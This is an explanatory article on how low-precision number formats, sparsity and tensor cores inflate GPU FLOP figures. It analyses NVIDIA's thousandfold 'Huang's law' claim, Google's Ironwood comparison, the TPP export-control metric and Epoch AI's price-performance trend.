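# How lower-precision number formats changed what a FLOP measures

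## What a FLOP is and how number formats changed it

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Floating-point form is the binary version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, and makers of AI chips usually quote it in teraFLOP/s (10¹² per second) or petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ per second). Two common measures of AI progress use FLOPs. Price-performance is either a chip's FLOP/s divided by its price or the total operations it can perform per dollar over an assumed lifetime. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

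Since about 2016, an operation in one year has not been the same thing as an operation in another, although analysts assume it is when they compare both measures across years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA makes more than 90% of the data-centre GPUs sold (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in later chips. Over the same years, the work moved from general-purpose cores to circuits that only multiply and add matrices. An operation counts as one FLOP whether it uses 32-bit numbers, which have more than four billion possible bit patterns, or 4-bit floating-point numbers, which can take fifteen values.

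### Why a multiply-add counts as two

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. A GPU's general-purpose cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, do both operations in one instruction. Early versions rounded the result after the multiplication and again after the addition. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA switched in 2010 to the fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, after the addition.

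By convention, a fused multiply-add counts as two FLOP because it performs a multiplication and an addition. A given calculation therefore has the same count whether or not the hardware fuses the steps. The convention is easy to check against a specification. NVIDIA (2019) lists 5,120 CUDA cores for its V100 chip and a 32-bit rate of 15.7 teraFLOP/s, which implies a clock speed of about 1.53 GHz at two operations per core per cycle. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would halve the reported rate.

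### How the bits divide

A floating-point number has three fields. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits after the binary point. For most bit patterns the value is

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − b) × (1 + m / 2^M)

where s is the sign bit, e the exponent field read as a whole number, b a fixed offset, m the mantissa field and M the number of mantissa bits. (The very smallest numbers drop the leading 1, which lets a format reach zero gradually.) Exponent bits buy range. Mantissa bits buy accuracy, because they set how closely the representable numbers sit together.

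| Format | Bits | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00001% |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.1% |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.1% |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.8% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 25% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 12.5% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 50% |

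The splits down to FP8 come from Semiconductor Engineering's *New AI Data Types Emerge*, and the FP4 split comes from Lynskey's slides in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. The last two columns follow from the splits and the few bit patterns each format reserves for infinities and errors. Rounding error is at most half the gap.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. FP16 has steps eight times finer, but values above 65,504 overflow and values much below 10⁻⁷ become zero, which can erase the tiny corrections that training applies to a model. BF16 avoids this by keeping the full range of FP32. TF32, despite its name, uses only 19 bits, combining the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16. Eight bits are too few for both good range and good precision, so the 8-bit format comes in two versions, one with more range and one with more precision. At 4 bits, the only available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1,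 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

### Block scaling, and why the sums stay wide

Eight magnitudes between 0 and 6 are no use for raw model weights, most of which are far smaller than 0.5. The remedy is to store a shared multiplier, or scale, with each small group of numbers. The MX formats, an open standard from the Open Compute Project, use blocks of 32 values, each with one 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. By Lynskey's figures, the scale brings total storage to 8.25 bits per number in MXFP8 and 4.25 in MXFP4. NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, uses two levels of scaling. Each block of 16 values has a scale in FP8, and the whole tensor (the array of numbers) has another in FP32, according to NVIDIA's account of the Blackwell Ultra chip. This comes to about 4.5 bits per number.

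If the largest value in a block is 0.9, and we ignore the tensor-level scale, using the full range of FP4 requires a scale of 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, because 6 is the largest FP4 value. The nearest power-of-two scales are 0.125, which puts 0.9 out of range, and 0.25, which turns 0.9 into 3.6. This rounds to 4 and is decoded as 1.0. An FP8 scale can be 0.15625, so 0.9 is decoded as 0.94. With either 0.25 or 0.15625, a value of 0.03 in the same block becomes zero. Small blocks limit this loss of precision because a large value affects only the few numbers that share its scale.

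A running total needs more precision than the numbers being multiplied. If a chip adds up a long list of ones in FP16, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the next representable number is 2,050 and adding 1 is not enough to reach it. The total would stop at 16 in E4M3 and at about 16.8 million in FP32. A large neural network adds up thousands of products for every output, so the hardware multiplies in the narrow format and accumulates in a wider one. NVIDIA's matrix circuits have been able to multiply FP16 numbers and accumulate in FP32 since they first appeared in 2017. The "FP8" in an FP8 FLOP therefore describes the inputs to the multiplication. Half of the counted operations are additions, which happen at higher precision.

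### Why fewer bits allow more operations

A simple binary multiplier combines every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other. Counting the implicit leading 1, that makes 24 × 24 = 576 bit products for FP32, 121 for FP16, 64 for BF16, 16 for E4M3 and 4 for FP4. The multiplier's area and energy shrink roughly in proportion to that number, so they fall much faster than the format's total bit count. The rest of the hardware does not shrink as fast. Registers and wires carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, and the accumulators stay wide. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that, in practice, halving the bits usually doubles the rate of operations.

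Another reason to use narrower formats is that a chip can read more numbers from memory each second. The B300, NVIDIA's 2025 data-centre chip, reads 8 terabytes per second, which is 4 trillion numbers in BF16 or about 14 trillion in NVFP4. Semiconductor Engineering points out that a chip can also store numbers in a narrow format and unpack them before computing. This reduces memory traffic but doesn't make the arithmetic faster, so a "4-bit model" does not always run on 4-bit FLOP.

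The doubling rule is a design choice, and NVIDIA has departed from it. According to NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-GPU servers, the FP4 rate rose by half from the B200 to the B300, while the FP8 and BF16 rates did not change. The 64-bit rate, which matters to scientific computing, fell from 296 to 10 teraFLOP/s per server.

### Tensor cores and the sparse rate

A tensor core is a circuit that does only matrix multiply-and-add. In each clock cycle, a first-generation tensor core, used in the V100, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the V100's 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 GHz can do 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion operations per second. That is 125 teraFLOP/s, which matches the tensor rate on the datasheet and is eight times the chip's FP32 rate. The narrower format accounts for only a factor of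 two, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI chips, lists about 31 teraFLOP/s for FP16 on the V100's general-purpose cores, twice the FP32 rate. The remaining factor of four comes from the matrix circuit.

A chip's "16-bit rate" is ambiguous. According to NVIDIA, the A100 of 2020 reaches 78 teraFLOP/s outside the tensor cores and 312 inside them. The "32-bit rate" is more ambiguous still, because for the Rubin chip of 2026 it could mean any of three figures that NVIDIA publishes: 130 teraFLOP/s for plain FP32, 400 for FP32 matrix products that the tensor cores emulate, and 2,000 for TF32.

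Tensor-core rates also come in a dense and a sparse version. The dense rate applies to ordinary matrices. The sparse rate, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100, applies when at least two of every four consecutive entries in one of the matrices are zero. The hardware skips the zeros, but the quoted rate includes the skipped multiplications, so it is normally double the dense rate. Weight matrices do not follow this pattern unless someone prunes them to fit, so the dense rate is the right one for most training.

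Dense and sparse figures are easy to mix up. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 gives the sparse BF16 figure, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, with an asterisk. Lockwood, on a personal reference site, lists both, 989 dense and 1,979 sparse. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows the FP8 rate rising from 4.5 petaFLOP/s on the B200 to 10 on the B300, and BF16 from 2.25 to 5. But the table uses dense figures for the B200 and sparse figures for the B300, so nearly all of the apparent doubling comes from the change of convention.

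### The specifications

All rates below are dense peak rates for one GPU, in teraFLOP/s. A peak rate is the theoretical maximum number of operations per second that a chip's maker states for a given number format.

| Chip (year of its design) | FP32, general cores | TF32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | – | 21.2 (general cores) | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | – | 125 | – | – |
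| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The figures come from NVIDIA's datasheets and product pages and are for the versions that plug into its multi-GPU servers. NVIDIA lists the P100 that fits an ordinary expansion slot at a slower 18.7 teraFLOP/s in FP16. For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA publishes mostly sparse totals for eight GPUs, so the table shows those totals divided by eight, with the sparse ones also halved. Versions of the same chips that share a board with an NVIDIA CPU are somewhat faster. NVIDIA's figures for the GB200 come to 10,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU in FP4 and 2,500 in BF16.

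Rubin is the newest NVIDIA data-centre chip on sale in late 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that systems built on Rubin brought in $20 billion in a single quarter. NVIDIA's headline rate for the chip, 50 petaFLOP/s, is a sparse FP4 rate for running finished models. The dense FP4 rate, which NVIDIA labels as the training rate, is 35 petaFLOP/s.

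From the H100 to Rubin, the FP32 rate grew 1.9-fold, BF16 fourfold and FP8 nearly ninefold. From the fastest format on one chip to the fastest on the other, the gain is almost eighteenfold. (On the B200, multiplying each 16-, 8- and 4-bit rate by its number of bits gives the same product every time, which is the idea behind counting in bit-operations.)

### From peak rate to learning

The rate a training run achieves on a chip is always lower than the chip's peak rate. The peak rate is calculated as if the chip held its highest clock speed and every arithmetic unit had numbers to work on in every cycle. Keeping the units supplied with numbers has become harder. The P100 could fetch one FP16 number from memory for every 58 operations it could perform. The B300 can fetch one NVFP4 number for about every 950 operations, so it has to reuse each number hundreds of times or leave units idle.

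Utilisation is the useful operations per second in a run divided by the peak rate of a named format, so it depends on which format is named. If a run gets 400 teraFLOP/s of useful work from each H100, its utilisation is 40% against the BF16 peak and 20% against the FP8 peak.

The number of operations the run needs doesn't depend on the chip. In most language models, each parameter takes part in one multiply-add for every token of text (a word or piece of a word), and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about two more. At two FLOP per multiply-add, the total is about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model of 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or some 42,000 hours on one H100 at 400 teraFLOP/s. If switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled the achieved rate, the hours would halve, but the training compute would still be 6 × 10²² FLOP.

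The number format may also affect how much a model learns per operation. Coarser formats add rounding error to every step, and the same 6 × 10²² FLOP may produce a worse model in FP8 than in BF16, or an equally good one. Researchers have to train the same model in both formats to find out, because specifications and operation counts don't measure learning.

The choice of number format affects both price-performance and estimates of training compute. Analysts usually calculate price-performance from a chip's peak rate, so it jumps when they switch to a narrower format. At a price of $30,000, an H100 delivers 2.2 gigaFLOP/s per dollar in FP32, 33 in BF16 and 66 in FP8. Training compute estimates depend less on the format when analysts derive them from parameters and tokens. But many estimates multiply the number of chips by the hours, the peak rate and an assumed utilisation, so using the peak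 rate for the wrong format can double or halve the result.

### Level shifts and growth rates

Epoch AI describes developers moving to lower-precision formats as hardware for them appears. Each move raises a series of FLOP figures once, which is a level shift rather than growth that continues every year. Format changes will eventually run out, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

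Drawing one trend line through a series that contains a jump can mislead. Suppose a chip rate grows 36% a year for eight years, which multiplies it by about 12. A single eightfold gain from a new format and a new kind of core would bring the total to about 94-fold. Spread evenly over the eight years, that looks like growth of 76% a year. Extending that line for another eight years forecasts a further 94-fold gain, while the underlying trend gives about 12-fold.

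Published growth rates differ by about this much. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance across AI chips has grown 36% a year, and counts tensor cores and new formats as additional gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 68.7% a year for NVIDIA's best data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Their 16-bit series uses FP32 rates before 2016, FP16 on general-purpose cores for the P100, and tensor-core rates from 2017. They argue that separating out tensor cores would misstate how much faster the chips became, which is true for anyone multiplying matrices in those years. They also estimate that FP16 hardware and tensor cores together raised performance roughly tenfold. In a series of evenly spaced points over eighteen years, a tenfold jump in the middle adds about 21% a year to the fitted trend. Without it, 68.7% becomes about 39%. The samples differ, so the near agreement with 36% may be partly luck,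 but the jump is large enough to account for most of the gap.

The lower figure may have the same problem. The FP16 column of Epoch's data lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOP/s, its rate on general-purpose cores, but the B200 at 2,200, its tensor-core rate. This makes the B200 look 17 times faster, though its tensor-core rate is only 2.2 times the H100's. If the 36% trend was calculated from that column, part of it also reflects the change in core type.

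## NVIDIA's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a chart in which the performance of a single GPU rose 1,000-fold in eight years. The chart ran from the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) gives the exact ratio as 1,053. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert the claim to growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

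Growth of this kind is called Huang's law, after Moore's law, the older observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post by Merritt, credits IEEE Spectrum with the name. The law has never had a fixed rate. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 Wall Street Journal column that put it at more than a doubling every two years, which could be far slower than the rate in the Computex chart. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's versions use each generation's peak rate in the narrowest format it supports.

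### Taking the ratio apart

Each row of this table removes one more difference between the two chips. Rates are in teraFLOP/s.

| Comparison | B200 | P100 | Gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Huang presented it | 20,000 | 19 | 1,053 | 138% |
| Without sparsity | 10,000 | 19 | 526 | 119% |
| Both chips in FP16 | 2,500 | 19 | 132 | 84% |
| Both in their multi-GPU server versions | 2,250 | 21.2 | 106 | 79% |
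| One B200 die instead of two | 1,125 | 21.2 | 53 | 64% |
| General-purpose cores only | 75 | 21.2 | 3.5 | 17% |

Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the move from 16 to 4 bits for another factor of four. Removing both leaves a gain of about 130 times and lowers the growth rate to 84% a year. The Next Platform's figure is 263 times because it removes the effect of the format change but not that of sparsity.

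The choice of product versions also raises the claimed gain a little. The 19 teraFLOP/s figure matches the slower, expansion-slot P100, while the 20,000 figure matches the faster B200 that comes paired with a CPU. Comparing the multi-GPU server versions of both chips lowers the gain to 106-fold.

The last two rows concern the hardware. The B200 consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, that work as one GPU. Each die reaches 1,125 teraFLOP/s in FP16, only 14% more than the single-die H100 of 2022. So nearly all the FP16 gain between those two generations came from adding a second die.

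The row for general-purpose cores rests on the assumption that those cores run FP16 at twice their FP32 rate on the B200, as they do on the H100. If so, the tensor cores make the B200 15 times faster than its general-purpose cores alone. This advantage was fourfold on the V100 and A100, and between sevenfold and eightfold on the H100. It grew because later tensor cores take in larger matrices and do more multiply-adds per cycle. The remaining 3.5-fold gain per die comes from finer manufacturing, higher clock speeds and additional cores, but the peak rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

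The 130-fold gain is still a gain in hardware, since a Blackwell GPU's peak speed at multiplying dense FP16 matrices is roughly 130 times a P100's. But by The Next Platform's estimates, a P100 cost about $5,000 at launch and a Blackwell GPU $35,000 to $40,000, a 7.5-fold rise. Per dollar, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 140-fold, and the dense FP16 gain to about 18-fold, or 43% a year.

### Dally's breakdown

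Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down a longer version of the same series. His Hot Chips conference keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), begins with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 teraFLOP/s in FP32, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 teraFLOP/s in sparse 8-bit arithmetic. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
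|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the quoted rates | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The first factor is surprisingly large. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the width three times, and each halving usually doubles a chip's rate, so one would expect a factor of 8, not 32. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, explains that he counts the multiplier's energy, which falls about fourfold with each halving. His 2023 slides roughly support this. They list 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an FP32 multiplication and addition together and 1.5 for the FP16 equivalent, so the energy falls threefold, while the circuit area falls fourfold. The total of 32 implies a factor of four for each of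 the first two halvings and a factor of two for the last.

Under Dally's method, the move from FP16 to FP4 would account for a factor of eight in the Computex chart, leaving a factor of 66 for everything else except sparsity. The datasheet gives a better answer for this purpose. A B200 has a peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s in dense FP16, and switching it to FP4 adds only a factor of four. Still, Dally, NVIDIA's own chief scientist, gives number formats more of the credit than a critic working from the datasheets would.

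"Complex instructions" mostly means tensor-core instructions. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules by Dally's accounting. The arithmetic for a single FP16 multiply-add uses another 1.5. Because a multiply-add counts as two operations, the total is about 16 picojoules per operation. A first-generation tensor-core instruction performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same 30, or about 1.1 per operation. That is a fourteenfold reduction, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. It is also close to the factor of 15 between the B200's tensor cores and its general-purpose cores, although the two calculations start from different data.

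Process technology contributes little. Dally credits it with a threefold gain in performance per watt. He says the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold from the 28-nanometre generation to the 4-nanometre one, although those names suggest a sevenfold shrinkage. The last factor comes from counting two dies as one GPU, and Dally admits that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" by doing so. Later in the lecture he says that the 5,000-fold gain is really 2,500-fold for that reason.

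His 2024 slides also put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold. A chip that is 5,000 times faster and 1,250 times more efficient draws four times as much power.

### Why the rate does not extrapolate

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law is based on the peak rates of only five GPUs or generations and mixes number formats. They call the mixing questionable for describing past progress and certainly wrong for predicting future progress, because bit widths cannot keep falling. The fastest trend in their own data, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is 65 percentage points a year below Huang's law.

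Another fourfold cut in width between 2024 and 2032 would reduce the format from 4 bits to 1 bit.

Other factors are running out as well. In the Singapore lecture, Dally puts the instruction overhead of current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating all of it would make them only slightly more efficient. A second doubling from sparsity would require models to work with three zeros in every four weights. NVIDIA could keep adding dies, but each one needs more silicon and power. The starting year also affects the measured growth. In Dally's series, the rate rose only 5.4-fold from 2012 to 2016, and a chart that begins in 2016 leaves out those slower years. Over the full twelve years, growth averages about 104% a year.

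Rubin, the 2026 chip, is an early test of whether the law still holds. At 138% a year, the B200's 20 petaFLOP/s in sparse FP4 would have grown to about 114 by 2026, but NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin, also in sparse FP4, is 50. The dense FP4 rate grew faster, rising 3.5-fold in two years, but this was still below the 5.7-fold rise implied by the law. Both chips' narrowest format is FP4, so none of the gain came from using fewer bits.

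Dally is more hopeful about narrower formats. Asked what comes after FP4, he said that one can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that arithmetic coding can store a symbol in less than one bit. Arithmetic coding compresses numbers for storage and transfer, but a chip would normally have to unpack them before multiplying. Dally also expects the next step down to be harder than the earlier ones. He said he hopes to keep doubling performance with every GPU generation. If a generation lasts two years, that would be a 16-fold gain in eight years, well short of a thousandfold.

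### What users gain from fewer bits

The gain from lower precision can be real even if it cannot be repeated. If a model's answers are as good in FP4 as in FP16, its owner gets four times the arithmetic from the same chip, and the coarser operations do not matter. The Next Platform argues that the drop in precision need not substantially hurt language models.

The gain from FP4 depends on techniques that make four-bit numbers more accurate, such as clipping. Clipping sets every weight beyond some limit to that limit, so the scale doesn't have to stretch to cover a few outliers. A stretched scale leaves wide gaps between the values FP4 can represent near zero, where most weights lie. Clipping therefore adds error to the outliers but reduces it for the other weights. Dally describes choosing the limit that minimises the total error, and says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. He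 estimates that NVFP4's block scales add roughly another bit's worth of accuracy.

Users do run large models in fewer than 16 bits. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, compared Google's Ironwood chip with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight language model, in FP8. Moving from 16 bits to FP8 doubles the arithmetic rate, which is half the fourfold gain included in the Computex chart. NVIDIA made a similar distinction. Dally's 2024 slides list a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at 1.4 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ per second) for running models and 720 petaFLOP/s for training them. Those totals match the sparse FP4 and FP8 rates, respectively.

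The sparsity factor is harder to obtain, because the model's owner has to prune the model and then retrain the remaining weights to make up for the lost accuracy.

When a language model writes an answer for a single user, memory speed matters far more than FLOP/s, because the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory for each token and uses each one in only one multiplication. The P100 reads about 0.73 terabytes per second and the B200 reads 8, an 11-fold gain. Storing the weights in NVFP4 instead of FP16 makes them about 3.6 times smaller, so the B200 can read roughly 39 times as many weights per second as the P100 can in FP16. The narrower format helps here, but the total gain is far below a thousandfold. Companies that serve many users at once can reuse each weight across their requests, which makes the arithmetic rate matter again.

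### Ironwood and El Capitan

Mixing formats can also distort a comparison between two machines of the same period. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) announced the seventh generation of the company's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A full pod links 9,216 chips and reaches 42.5 exaFLOP/s. Google described this as more than 24 times the compute power of the world's largest supercomputer, El Capitan, which it listed at 1.7 exaFLOP/s.

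The announcement's main text gives no number format for either machine, and FP8 appears only in the captions to its charts. Google (2025) states in its slides for the Hot Chips conference that the 4,614 teraFLOP/s behind the pod figure is each chip's FP8 rate. El Capitan achieved its 1.7 exaFLOP/s in FP64 on a standard benchmark, while Google's figure is a theoretical peak, as the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan points out in TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best* (2025).

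Prickett Morgan puts El Capitan's peak in FP8 at 87.36 exaFLOP/s, about twice the pod's, so the pod's apparent 25-fold lead disappears when both machines are measured in FP8. Each Ironwood chip has about 2.4 times the FP8 rate of one of El Capitan's 44,544 processors, but El Capitan has almost five times as many processors as the pod has chips.

Adjusting only for the number of bits would not have corrected the error. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* multiplies El Capitan's 1.7 exaFLOP/s by eight, because FP64 numbers are eight times as wide as FP8 numbers. The pod's figure is still about three times the result, 13.6 exaFLOP/s. The other factor of six comes from using a peak speed instead of a measured one, and from hardware that speeds up by more than the ratio of the bits when it switches to a narrow format.

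Google's slides also credit Ironwood with more than ten times the compute of the TPU v5p, an earlier chip. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) finds a fivefold gain when both chips use BF16, and a tenfold gain only when Ironwood uses FP8. The v5p has no FP8 hardware, so its FP8 figure is emulated, as Google notes in a caption.

A year before Google, NVIDIA made a similar comparison. In NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up*, Huang says the world has perhaps three exaflop machines, then presents a single rack as "an exaflop AI system". Supercomputer rankings use FP64, and a rack of 72 B200s would reach about 0.003 exaFLOP/s at their FP64 rate.

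## Performance per dollar since 2023, counted in bit-operations

A change of number format looks less like progress if analysts count bits as well as operations. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in the format:

TPP = peak rate in teraFLOP/s × bits

TPP is measured in trillions of bit-operations per second. An H100 reaches 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. In FP8 it reaches 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Switching to FP8 doubles the FLOP/s figure but leaves TPP unchanged, apart from rounding. The same is true of any chip whose rate doubles whenever the width halves.

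Epoch AI used TPP in 2026 to measure computing power per dollar, and found that it had grown 49% a year since 2023. About nine of those 49 percentage points come from rating a single chip, the GB300, in FP4 instead of FP8.

### A unit from export law

TPP comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more on operations times bits and also had fast links to other chips. NVIDIA avoided the rule by selling an A100 with slower links, called the A800. A year later the department dropped the link condition and gave the measure its present name. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

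The rule uses dense rates. If a chip's TPP varies by format, the highest one counts. That makes sense for a regulator, since a company could otherwise design a chip that was slow only in the format the rule checked. Using the highest TPP is riskier in a price series, because a chip that is unusually fast in one format will look like a bargain even to buyers who use another.

Officials have also used TPP to ration chips. A US government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes a licence exception that let each end user in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

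### Where TPP still depends on the format

This table multiplies the dense rates in NVIDIA's specifications by the number of bits.

| Chip | FP32, general cores | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 339 | 339 (general cores) | – | – |
| V100 | 502 | 2,000 | – | – |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | – | – |
| H100 | 2,144 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 2,400 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
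| B300 | 2,400 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 4,160 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

TPP works as intended on the H100 and B200, where throughput doubles when the number of bits halves. But the B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is 1.5 times higher at 4 bits than at 8. Del Sozzo and colleagues note this exception to the doubling rule and put the FP4-to-FP8 speed ratio at 3.1, using a rounded FP4 rate of 14,000 teraFLOP/s.

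Rubin departs from the rule between 16 and 8 bits, where its rate rises more than fourfold. Its TPP is therefore 1.8 times the B200's at 16 bits and 3.9 times at 8 or 4 bits. Anyone who adds Rubin to a TPP series has to choose between those gains, and TPP provides no basis for choosing.

TPP also doesn't distinguish between core types. It rose sixfold from the P100 to the V100, mostly because the V100 added tensor cores. A TPP series that begins before 2017 therefore has the same jump as a FLOP/s series.

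The choice of format also matters for policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a change in the export rules narrowed the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The first figure matches the B300's TPP in FP4, at the rounded rate, divided by the TPP of the older H20, a slowed-down chip that NVIDIA made for China. The second matches the same B300 value divided by the TPP of the H200, also an older chip. With the B300's 8-bit TPP, the gap would have narrowed from about 15-fold to 2.3-fold.

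### Epoch AI's quarterly series

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the TPP of all the AI chips sold and divided it by the money spent on them. The series covers 24 chips from six companies: NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Chips that sold in larger volumes count for more, so the result is the average performance per dollar spent, not the performance per dollar of the best-value chip.

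A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, after adjustment for inflation. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, it is 45%.

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. This shift came from the timing of NVIDIA's products. In the third quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 still accounted for about 70% of the spending in Epoch's data. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU, accounted for 79%. The three years include only one such changeover, so we can learn little from the 49% about what happens between one generation and the next.

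Some of the gain came without new hardware. The H100's performance per dollar rose 25% over the period because the price Epoch lists for it fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and because inflation made each dollar worth less.

Prices are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA doesn't publish list prices for most of these chips, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses manufacturing cost, which leaves out the profit margin an outside buyer would pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much. Epoch warns that this method overstates both chips' advantage. The method has little effect on the trend, since a fit to only the NVIDIA chips that Epoch lists separately gives 48% a year.

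### Rating the GB300 at 8 bits

Epoch AI doesn't name the format behind each chip's TPP, but its figures for the GB300 fit only FP4. By NVIDIA's specifications, each GPU in a GB300 system reaches 15,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 and 5,000 in FP8, which gives a TPP of 60,000 in FP4 and 40,000 in FP8. Epoch puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The expansion-slot P100 has a TPP of 299, so the GB300's TPP is 200 times as high in FP4 but only 134 times as high in FP8.

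The implied prices also support a TPP of 60,000 for the GB300. Epoch puts the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times that of an H100, which implies a price of about $42,000 at a TPP of 60,000. A TPP of 40,000 would imply a price of $28,000, well below the $37,000 that Epoch's figures imply for the older GB200.

| Chip and format | TPP | Implied price | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
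| H100, any format | 15,832 | $26,000 | 1.00 |
| GB200, any format | 40,000 | $37,000 | 1.76 |
| GB300, 4 bits | 60,000 | $42,000 | 2.33 |
| GB300, 8 bits | 40,000 | $42,000 | 1.55 |

The GB300 delivers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 in FP4, but 12% less in FP8, where it costs more for the same performance. The improvement over the P100 that Epoch reports also shrinks, from 200-fold to about 134-fold in performance and from 37-fold to about 25-fold in performance per dollar.

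The GB300 took more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so changing its rating shifts the whole series. Refitting Epoch's trend with the GB300 at 8 bits gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. The rough doubling after mid-2024 becomes growth of about 65% a year, and price-performance stops rising in the last quarter. The 40% rate is still inside Epoch's interval, but only coincidentally, because Epoch obtained the interval by resampling its data, which captures the scatter around the trend and not the effect of choosing a different format.

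Both ratings are correct. A company that runs its models in FP4 gets 50% more arithmetic from a GB300 than from a GB200, while one that uses FP8 or BF16 gets no increase. The 12% loss doesn't reflect the chip's full value, because buyers also pay for memory, which TPP doesn't count. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 270 gigabytes for the B300 and 192 for the B200.

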